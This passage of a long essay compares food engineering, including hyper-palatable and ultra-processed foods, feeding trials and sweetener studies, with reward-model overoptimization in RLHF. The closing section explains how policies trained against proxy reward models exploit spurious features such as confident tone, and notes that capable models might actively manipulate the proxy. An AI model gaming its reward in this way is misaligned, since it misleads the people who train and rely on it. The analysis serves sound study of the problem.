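The earlier gap is also ambiguous, because tobacco companies may have made their foods saltier and fattier or may have bought brands that already were. Fenster notes that the study can't establish cause. Fazzino says of motive in the KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*, "The question about their intent — we can't really say from this data." The thesis doesn't require intent, but it does require a search, and nutrient data can't show whether one took place.

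More documents may emerge from a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney filed on 2 December 2025. According to *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (Ludwig, 2026), the suit alleges that several large food companies knowingly marketed addictive, hyper-palatable food.

In the 2025 data, the United States had one of the highest shares of hyper-palatable foods, at about 63%, compared with 68% in Bulgaria and 54% in Australia, which had the lowest. Half of American foods were both hyper-palatable and ultra-processed, the highest proportion of any country in the data.

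Volunteers, companies and governments contributed the data, and most of the items were packaged or ready-made, so these shares don't describe whole national diets. For example, if Australia's 54% was the lowest share, Italy's must have been higher, yet Jun and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only 29% in the Italian food supply. *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods* (Fazzino, Summo and Pasqualone, 2024) links Italy's low share to the fact that it has largely kept local food production. Italy also differs from the United States in its cooking, prices and shopping habits, any of which could contribute.

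These figures can only partly test the thesis, because the definition of hyper-palatable food counts actual fat, sugar and sodium. It therefore detects concentration but not imitation. A strawberry sweet with no strawberries could fall below every threshold, while a good cheese could meet the definition. In Italy the fat-and-sodium group consists largely of speciality meats and cheeses, whose makers used salt and fat long before anyone used response surfaces to optimize recipes. Across the 17 countries, between 14% and 36% of foods were hyper-palatable without being ultra-processed.

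It also means little that the average hyper-palatable food far exceeds the thresholds, because any group selected for being above a line has an average above it. The trend over time is more informative. Jun and colleagues report that between 1988 and 2018, hyper-palatable foods in the United States increased by 14% and ultra-processed foods by only 4%. The growth in processing seems too small to explain the whole change in composition, so part of the change may have come from a search that made processed foods richer or saltier.

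### Whether taste still predicts nutrients

If manufacturers strip out what cues signal, taste should become a worse guide to nutrients as processing increases. Teo, Tso and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Taste of Modern Diets*, using 263 foods and drinks commonly consumed in Singapore. A trained panel had scored tastes from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these scores and nutrient content within each NOVA processing category. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

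| Taste and nutrient | Unprocessed | Processed | Ultra-processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness and sugar | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sweetness and sugar, without drinks | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Saltiness and sodium | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Fat sensation and fat | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Umami (savoury taste) and protein | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

(Some of these values are square roots of the share of variance that Teo and colleagues give.)

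The link between sweetness and sugar is the only one that is weaker in ultra-processed foods than in unprocessed ones, and most of that difference disappears when drinks are excluded. Teo and colleagues write that removing drinks did not affect the associations, but in their figures the correlation between sweetness and sugar for ultra-processed items rises from 0.42 to 0.68.

The researchers suggest that sweeteners such as aspartame may explain the weaker link. Another possible reason is that the analysis combines drinks with solid food. A drink with 10% sugar can taste as sweet as a biscuit with far more, which blurs the relationship even if every item contains sugar. Drinks made up 61 of the 109 ultra-processed items but only 3 of the 72 unprocessed ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare sugary drinks and diet drinks on their own.

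Correlations can also miss a change that affects every food equally. If all manufacturers halved the sugar per unit of sweetness, the correlation would stay the same. The averages help here:

| Average per item | Unprocessed | Processed | Ultra-processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness (0–100) | 12.8 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| Sugar, g per 100 g | 4.1 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Saltiness (0–100) | 7.9 | 27.2 | 8.3 |
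| Protein, g per 100 g | 4.1 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Fibre, g per 100 g | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ultra-processed items were about 2.2 times as sweet as unprocessed ones and contained 2.5 times as much sugar. The sweetest ultra-processed item scored 66 for sweetness and the sweetest unprocessed item scored 46, so the cue went beyond its range in unprocessed foods, but sugar increased along with it. The ultra-processed items had less fibre, which may once have accompanied sweetness in fruit, though sweetness doesn't directly signal it. As with the candy bar, this is a compound failure only if the goal includes fibre.

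The "processed" category consists mainly of savoury dishes made from fresh food with added salt, oil or sugar. These dishes tasted saltier and fattier than the ultra-processed items and had just as little fibre. Cooks can evidently strengthen a cue by tasting a sauce and adding salt, without a laboratory.

The surviving links between taste and nutrients are compatible with the thesis, since sugar is a cheap source of sweetness and salt is a cheap source of saltiness. Umami is a harder test, because monosodium glutamate can make food taste savoury without any protein, which is expensive. If the thesis is right, the link between savoury taste and protein should be weaker in ultra-processed foods, but it was no weaker. This is only modest evidence against the thesis, because most of the ultra-processed items weren't savoury and the link was already weak in unprocessed food.

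The method may overstate the links between taste and nutrients. When the panel hadn't tasted a food, Teo and colleagues gave it the taste scores of a similar food, chosen partly for its nutrient content. They also didn't measure smells, and flavourings can replace strawberries most cheaply by imitating their smell.

Results from other countries are roughly the same. Teo and colleagues cite Dutch research that found stronger links between taste and nutrients in raw and moderately processed foods than in highly processed ones, and a French study that found some links to be weaker in ultra-processed foods. A review, *The Influence of Taste Liking*, concludes that taste tracks nutrients in several countries, but less closely in complex foods. Gearhardt and colleagues argue that additives can separate taste from nutrition. This is plainly true of individual products, but across the food supply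 the basic tastes still carry much of the information they used to.

### Shelf life, cheap ingredients and the industry's reply

Dinerstein, who writes for the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, explains Lunchables without appealing to exploitation. A packed lunch has to last through time in a factory, a warehouse, a shop and a school locker, while its fats turn rancid, its cheese dries out and its crackers go soft. Manufacturers therefore separate fresh foods into stable components and rebuild them, which destroys much of the aroma and texture. They add salt, sugar, fat and flavourings to restore what is lost in processing and storage, which Dinerstein calls "sensory repair".

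The history of refining supports part of this account. Gearhardt and colleagues describe how machinery was producing cheap white flour, sugar and oil by the late nineteenth century, and how refining removed fibre and micronutrients but made these ingredients stable enough to store. That was long before anyone used response surfaces to design snacks. Food companies inherited cheap, stripped ingredients and then looked for ways to make them appealing, so much of the nutrient loss did not begin as a trade-off for stronger cues.

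Repair also describes what happened to low-fat meat well, but it doesn't explain why a flavour should fade quickly, since someone repairing a stale-tasting snack would want the flavour of a fresh one, including its aftertaste. Nor does it explain a taste that is stronger than the fresh version's. The average sweetness of ultra-processed food can't settle this, because the category contains so many sweets and soft drinks, which would be sweet however people made them. A fairer test would compare factory biscuits and soup with their home-made versions. If repair is the whole explanation, the two versions should taste about equally strong. If companies are also searching for a stronger response, the factory versions should taste stronger, especially in brands that have gone through many rounds of testing.

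Additives don't help to choose between these accounts. *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* describes researchers using cosmetic additives as a sign that a company has optimized a product for profit. But a company that only wanted to cut costs would need flavouring to hide the missing fruit, and one that only wanted a longer shelf life would need it to replace lost aroma.

The Consumer Brands Association, replying for the food industry, told The Examination that packaged-food manufacturers follow government nutrition policy and provide "safe, affordable and convenient products". This fairly describes why many people buy Lunchables, and nothing in Schmidt's documents contradicts it. But it doesn't address whether the companies also made the products harder to resist, which is a question for feeding trials.

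Kraft Heinz, which now owns Lunchables, points out that it has had no connection with Philip Morris since 2007. It says its products now include affordable options with more protein and whole grains, less sugar and sodium, and no artificial dyes. Schmidt sees these changes as a way to keep worried customers, and notes that the toy-like design remains. Both descriptions may be accurate. A company has good reason to pay for whole grains once parents look for them on the box, even if children can't taste the difference.

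## Trials of how people respond to engineered food

Feeding trials, unlike company records, can show whether people eat more of a product than they would of ordinary food. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial, run at the US National Institutes of Health. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

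The meals on both diets offered nearly the same calories, fat, sugar, salt and fibre, but people ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other. All the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake hardly changed.

Better taste doesn't seem to explain the difference. People rated the two diets about equally pleasant and ate about the same amount of sugar on both (93 g and 97 g a day). But a trial of 20 people could miss a small difference in taste, and the diets also differed in several other ways.

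The ultra-processed food contained so little fibre that the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks. With drinks included, both sets of meals supplied about 1 kcal per gram. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals supplied 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. The figures without drinks probably matter more, because drinks do little to fill people up.

People ate about 17 kcal more per minute when given the ultra-processed meals, perhaps because softer food is easier to chew and swallow.

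Some researchers think people keep eating until they have had a certain amount of protein. Protein supplied 15.6% of the energy in the unprocessed diet and 14% in the ultra-processed one, so someone who always eats 350 kcal of protein would eat 2,244 kcal of the first diet and 2,500 kcal of the second. Hall and colleagues calculate that this effect could explain at most about half of the extra eating. They also ask why people who were short of protein didn't choose the foods that contained more of it. If the effect is real, a manufacturer who replaces protein with starch would save money and sell more food without making any cue stronger.

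The ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day of ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week at a local supermarket, against $151 for the unprocessed meals. This fits the thesis's condition that it costs less to produce a cue without what it signals, but these prices are for whole diets, not for two ways of producing the same cue.

The size of the effect also depended on the menu and perhaps on time. One day a week, people stayed in a sealed chamber with a separate menu and ate about the same amount on both diets. The average gap between the diets narrowed from roughly 560 kcal a day in the first week to 459 in the second.

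A Japanese trial found an even larger gap of 813.5 kcal a day, according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*. But it included only nine men, each diet lasted a week, and the men knew which diet they were eating. They also ate about 35 g of fibre a day on the ultra-processed diet and 50 g on the other, so the trial can't separate the effect of processing from that of fibre.

### Energy density and hyper-palatable food

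Hall then designed a trial to separate some of these features. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results for 18 people who ate each of four diets for a week. The last column of the table shows how much more they ate on each diet than on the minimally processed one.

| Diet | Share of energy from hyper-palatable food | Energy density without drinks | Extra intake per day |
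|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 kcal/g | – |
| Ultra-processed | 55% | 1.01 kcal/g | About 170 kcal |
| Ultra-processed and energy-dense | 56% | 1.90 kcal/g | About 800 kcal |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense and hyper-palatable | 74% | 1.95 kcal/g | About 1,000 kcal |

Raising the energy density added about 630 kcal a day, far more than chance would explain. Switching to ultra-processed food added about 170 kcal and making the dense diet more hyper-palatable added about 200, but either difference could be due to chance. The trial was also a stronger test of density, because Hall nearly doubled it but raised the share of hyper-palatable food by only 18 percentage points. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025, so the full results could change these estimates.

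The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024) summarized the findings as "We love and cannot stop eating yummy high-calorie foods." The evidence supports "high-calorie" better than "yummy", because people again rated the meals as about equally pleasant.

People eat less food when it is more energy-dense, but they don't cut back enough to offset the extra calories. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed the 2019 trial and concluded that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the same trial ate an average of 666 g at an unprocessed meal and 424 g at an ultra-processed one, excluding drinks. They ate 36% less by weight at the ultra-processed meal, but would have had to eat about 45% less to keep their energy intake the same.

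Drying or refining a food concentrates its energy and removes something filling in the same step, whatever the maker's aim, so energy density doesn't fit neatly into either half of the thesis.

Eating speed did not differ significantly between the diets in Hall's interim results, so it probably doesn't explain the effect of density there. It did have a lasting effect on how much people ate in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, in which Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that they eat slowly. A soft texture needn't signal any nutrient to have this effect. It may let people swallow more before they feel full, which delays the body's correction of how much they eat.

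### Ultra-processed food that meets official guidelines

Most ultra-processed diets are low in fibre and high in salt and saturated fat. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, tested an ultra-processed diet that followed the UK's official guidelines against a minimally processed diet that also followed them. For the trial, called UPDATE, they recruited 55 overweight or obese staff from a London hospital, 50 of them women, who normally got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. Each person was to eat both diets at home, for eight weeks each, with a four-week break between them. The ultra-processed diet included reformulated breakfast cereals and ready meals.

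People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference was about 1 percentage point, or about 1 kg, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points.

*Bing Crosby Science*, an essay in Uncertainty Principles by a critic of the field, argues that weight loss on an ultra-processed diet contradicts the belief that such food makes people overeat. This is a good objection to claims about all ultra-processed food. But people also lost weight because they had joined a diet study and switched to healthier food, and comparing the two diets largely removes those influences. Jules Griffin, a nutrition researcher at the University of Aberdeen, makes a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods*.

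According to the essay, the difference was not statistically significant among the people who finished the trial, while Dicken and colleagues call those results consistent with the main ones. Both could be true, because a similar estimate from fewer people is less certain.

The trial can't show which feature caused the difference, because the ultra-processed diet was more energy-dense, came in its branded packaging, and was rated higher for flavour and convenience. Ten of the 12 people who dropped out did so while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, as the "customers get what they want" account would predict. However, people also reported fewer savoury cravings on the minimally processed diet and found it easier to resist the food they craved most, so they apparently had more control over what they ate on the diet whose flavour they liked less.

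In June 2026, three researchers, including Forde, reviewed five trials of ultra-processed food in *Science*. According to the University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026), they found only weak support for an effect of processing itself. They thought soft texture, high energy density, saturated fat, salt, and a lack of fibre and protein were more likely causes. Griffin objects that large observational studies still link ultra-processed food to disease after adjusting for several of these nutrients.

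This dispute matters to governments that want to regulate ultra-processed food as a category, but it matters less to the thesis. A firm looking for a stronger response would change texture, density and fat, and the thesis doesn't depend on processing having any effect beyond those changes.

Another trial from 2026 tested for such an effect with single meals. Zach Hutelin, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and their colleagues enrolled 57 healthy-weight adults to compare an ultra-processed meal with a less processed one that had nearly identical nutrients. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports that insulin rose more after the ultra-processed meal. FoundMyFitness' *ultra processed foods* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which one meal contained egg, banana, dried cranberries and cheese, and the other included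 sliced turkey, instant mashed potato, a cookie and cereal.

People liked both kinds of food equally and offered to pay similar amounts for them. The food's effect on the body therefore changed without changing how much people said they valued it. FoundMyFitness also reports that in a Danish trial of 43 young men, three weeks of ultra-processed food harmed metabolism and reproductive health even without excess calories. If so, a food can harm people's health without making them eat more of it.

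### The value of fat and carbohydrate together

The clearest human evidence for exaggeration comes from foods that combine fat and carbohydrate, a mixture that is rare in nature. To test whether people value the mixture beyond its parts, researchers need to compare snacks with equal calories. Suppose people would pay $2 for cheese (mostly fat) and $2 for pretzels (mostly carbohydrate). If they cared only about energy, they should also pay $2 for a pastry with the same number of calories. Paying more would suggest that they value the combination itself.

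According to Dolan's summary of a 2018 study by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, people would pay more per calorie for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for equally liked snacks rich in only one. The combined snacks also produced more activity in the striatum, a deep part of the brain that helps govern reward and habit. Brunstrom and colleagues report that studies in the United States and Britain have replicated the finding that combined foods are more rewarding.

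Rats seem to respond in a similar way. *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats* reports that a mixture of fat and carbohydrate made rats eat as much as a snack food did, but neither ingredient did so alone.

In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021) found that fat and carbohydrate interact to increase food reward in people of healthy weight, but not in people who were overweight or obese. This would be surprising if the extra value of the mixture were the main reason people gain weight. The response might fade as people gain weight, or other causes of weight gain might matter more.

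Eating these foods may also change what people like. Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023) gave some people a snack high in fat and sugar every day for eight weeks, and gave others a snack low in both. Those who ate the richer snack came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake, although their weight didn't change. This supports Braganza's argument that markets can shape preferences as well as satisfy them.

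These snacks contained the energy that their taste suggested, so the studies show an exaggerated response without a missing nutrient. They also show that people value the mixture highly, but not that firms found it by searching.

### How flavours come to signal calories

Newborn babies like sweetness, but people and animals have to learn the nutritional value of many other flavours. In some experiments, researchers gave rats an unsweetened flavoured drink and put sugar directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour even though they never tasted the sugar with it, according to *Combined compared to dissociated oral and intestinal sucrose stimuli*. Sensors in the gut detect the nutrients and send signals to the brain, which gradually links the flavour to the nutrients.

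Learning from calories should make a strawberry flavour somewhat less appealing if it never brought any nutrients. But if a maker replaced strawberries with flavouring, sugar and starch, the gut would still detect plenty of energy. The eater would then learn to like the flavour more, and nothing in this process would register the missing fibre. This learning therefore protects people from flavours without calories, which are the kind of empty cue that saves a snack maker the least money.

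In a 2017 study, Maria Veldhuizen, Dana Small and colleagues tested how people respond to drinks whose sweetness doesn't match their calories. They sweetened the drinks with sucralose and added energy with maltodextrin, a nearly tasteless carbohydrate, so that they could vary one without the other. The body's metabolic response was larger when the sweetness was in proportion to the energy, and some lower-calorie drinks produced a larger response than higher-calorie ones. Dolan adds that the size of this response predicted how much people came to like a drink's flavour.

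A mismatch between sweetness and calories can therefore weaken learning, so a drink maker who wanted customers to become attached to a flavour would do better to match the two, as ordinary sugar does. The study doesn't show that a drink with exaggerated sweetness and no calories would beat its competitors.

Small's group tested longer exposure in a trial that Jelle Dalenberg and colleagues published in 2020. People drank seven sweetened drinks over about ten days. Those whose drinks contained both sucralose and maltodextrin became less sensitive to insulin, and their brains responded less to sweetness. Neither ingredient had this effect alone. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* argues that sweeteners disrupt the reward system, and it calls the separation of sweetness from calories "nutritional decoupling". The trial was small, but it is some evidence against the idea that this separation is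 harmful in itself. The drink with sucralose alone separated sweetness from calories completely, yet it did less damage than the drink that also contained carbohydrate.

### Low-calorie sweeteners and weight

The body could also correct for an empty cue by making people hungrier later. If it corrected fully, replacing sugar with a sweetener wouldn't affect weight. If sweetness without energy disrupted people's appetites, they might even gain weight.

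Short experiments show little sign of confusion. *Taste of Things to Come* describes one in which people rinsed their mouths with sugar, sucralose, maltodextrin or plain water. The rinse made no difference to how much they then ate at a buffet, although it did affect some of their hormones. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* explains that sweet taste and later signals from the gut are partly separate sources of information. Two equally sweet drinks can therefore have different effects after someone swallows them.

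Longer trials suggest that people do not fully replace the missing calories. In 2012 Janne de Ruyter and colleagues published a trial in which 641 Dutch children received one small can of drink a day for 18 months. Each can contained either sugar, with about 104 kcal, or sweeteners, and the children weren't told which they had. Some weight gain was normal because the children were growing, but those given the sugar-free drink gained 6.35 kg, while those given the sugary drink gained 7.37 kg.

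A 2022 World Health Organization review found that adults who used sweeteners in trials ended up about 0.7 kg lighter on average than those who didn't. Observational studies, however, linked sweeteners to higher weight, possibly because people who are gaining weight switch to diet drinks. The trials are better evidence about cause, but most were short, and their results depend on what the sweetener replaces. A sweetener removes energy from the diet when it replaces sugar but not when it replaces water.

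These trials are evidence against the assumption that an empty cue always harms the chooser. Someone who wants to lose weight chooses the drink because it lacks sugar, as in the earlier discussion of aspartame. The trials provide little evidence about someone who buys a fruit-flavoured snack for the fruit.

### Dopamine and the idea of hijacked reward

A popular explanation for overeating is that engineered food, like drugs, makes the brain release an unusually large amount of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, tested this in 50 adults. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Newly released dopamine displaces some of the tracer, so a drop in binding indicates a release.

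The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast and again after a 418 kcal vanilla milkshake rich in fat and sugar. Average binding in the striatum was 2.9 both times. The change varied a lot between people and was not reliably related to body fat. In an exploratory comparison, people whose binding fell rated the milkshake more pleasant than those whose binding rose (73 against 48). Larger responses in some regions were weakly associated with eating more cookies at a later buffet.

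Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023) had found a response in a pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues suspect that some positive results from earlier small studies were due to chance. They also acknowledge that their method can detect only fairly large releases. Stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by 10% to 20%, but nicotine reduces it by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect any effect. Since nicotine is addictive, a small dopamine response is poor evidence that a product is not addictive.

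People who compare food with drugs often quote figures from rats, obtained by sampling the fluid around brain cells through a fine probe. In these studies, dopamine typically reaches about 150% of its resting level after food, 200% after nicotine and up to 1,000% after amphetamine. These percentages measure dopamine itself, whereas the human figures measure the tracer's binding, so they aren't directly comparable. If the two scales moved roughly in proportion, the rise after food would reduce binding by only about 1%. Repeated scans of the same person can differ by about 6%, so even a trial of 50 people could easily miss such a change.

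Darcey's result is therefore compatible with the rat figures. It is good evidence against the claim that a milkshake affects dopamine as strongly as a stimulant drug does, but it doesn't show that dopamine plays no part in overeating. The thesis doesn't depend on how dopamine in the striatum responds, only on whether people choose or eat more.

### Exaggeration and emptiness in the same meal

The study closest to a test of both halves of the thesis is Brunstrom and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2019 trial. They looked at 1,680 meals and measured how evenly each one's energy came from carbohydrate and fat. If $x$ is the share from carbohydrate, counting only those two nutrients, their "blend index" is

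$$1 - |2x - 1|.$$

A food scores 1 if fat and carbohydrate supply equal energy, and 0 if it contains only one of them. Ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82 and unprocessed lunches 0.74, with a slightly larger gap at dinner. People tended to eat more energy when the mix was more even. They often made such a mix themselves by combining a fatty food with a starchy one, but ultra-processed foods came largely pre-mixed.

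People also chose differently when fruit and vegetables were plentiful. On the unprocessed diet, foods with less than 1 kcal per gram made up 52% of what they ate by weight. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people accepted fewer calories to get vitamins and minerals, a behavior the researchers call "micronutrient deleveraging". If so, the loss of nutrients would matter in its own right, because people could not make this trade on a diet without these foods.

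The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Fruit and vegetables are also bulky, and some are sweet. People ate 99% of their blueberries but only 25% of their side salad, which is hard to explain if they were mainly seeking vitamins. The blend index and the weight of low-energy foods together predicted intake well, but people chose both themselves, and the researchers did not vary either one independently.

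None of these trials varied an exaggerated cue and a missing nutrient separately in the same food. Hall's follow-up didn't include a diet that was hyper-palatable but low in energy density, so it can't show whether the two features together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. A direct test would need four versions of a food, such as strawberry yoghurt with a normal or strong flavour, each made with and without fruit. Compared with the normal-flavoured yoghurt with fruit, people might eat 20 kcal more if only the flavour were stronger, 30 kcal more if only the fruit were missing, and 90 kcal more if both were changed. The separate effects would add up to 50 kcal, so the other 40 would come from the combination.

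The thesis could still hold without those 40 kcal, because a maker has reason to make both changes if one increases sales and the other saves money. It would be harder to defend if the stronger flavour had no effect in either version, since the maker would then have no reason to pay for it.

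## Experiments that train policies against learned reward models

AI researchers run the search themselves, so they can repeat it and check both the proxy and the goal at every stage, whereas researchers in a feeding trial can test a finished food but not rerun the search that produced it.

The usual way to train a policy on people's comparisons of answers, through a reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each answer a number. If answers A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer A is

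$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Adding 10 points to every score would not change that rate, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Developers can optimize against these scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

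A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones that people compared. Developers therefore try to keep the policy $\pi$ close to the starting policy $\pi_0$ by subtracting a penalty from the average reward:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and average it over the trained policy's answers. For best-of-n, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 when $n$ is 4 and 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the penalty, which allows stronger optimization.

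### A gold model in place of people

Having people judge answers at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies.

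The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Further gains on a proxy that lower the true score are called *overoptimization*. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends downwards, but their values differ between the two methods.

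We can find each peak by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. The gold score is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},$$

and its height is $\beta$ times this distance. The gold score is back where it started at $e$ times the distance, or about 2.7 times.

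Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would require choosing from about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can go too far much more easily, because without a penalty $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

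Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the proxy any faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

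The KL penalty made training converge earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so developers could have got the same result by stopping training early without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Which failures the curves show

Gao and colleagues interpret their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of failure. They link regressional failure to $\alpha$, because the search partly selects answers that the reward model overrates by chance. But as in the earlier models, independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise in the gold score, so its fall must have another cause.

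They attribute most of the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Causal failure would look much like regressional failure in these curves. If informative answers tend to be long and the proxy learns to reward length, training would produce longer answers that are no more informative.

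Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture adversarial failure, because they thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively. They warn that the formulas may break down for models that can do so.

This mapping is a reasonable interpretation, but the shape of a curve can't prove it, because the gold score could fall whether the answers became longer, lost correct content or both. The experiment also doesn't measure the gap between the gold model and what people need. If people prefer answers that only look right, a proxy that matches their choices perfectly could still reward wrong answers.

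### What later work revises

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the gold score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The article also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

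*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measured how often true reward rose and then fell in simple environments such as small grids and branching trees. This happened in 19.3% of its experiments. The researchers made their proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, so this figure isn't a forecast for language models, whose reward models have more systematic errors.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$, the largest possible gain in true score grows roughly as

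$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

In the model behind this formula, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution, and comparisons are the only way to learn which answers are better. A larger $K$ allows more selective choice, but this helps only if the comparisons contain enough information to choose well. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving farther from the starting policy can't raise the maximum gain.

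Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root did about as well, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports this exact formula.

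If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to improve a policy. The formula describes the height of the peak, not the decline after it. The experiments used best-of-n and a calculation that imitates ideal training with a KL penalty, so nobody has yet tested the formula by training policies or collecting human labels.

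### A rare answer with the highest reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. A policy can give three answers to a prompt. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
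|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer has the lowest quality and the highest reward. But it is so rare that reward and quality are still positively correlated across the original policy's answers. Developers who checked the reward model on a few typical answers would probably conclude that it works.

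The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Gans shows that as the penalty weakens towards zero, the policy ends up giving only the third answer. We can use the same formula to see what happens on the way:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
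|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
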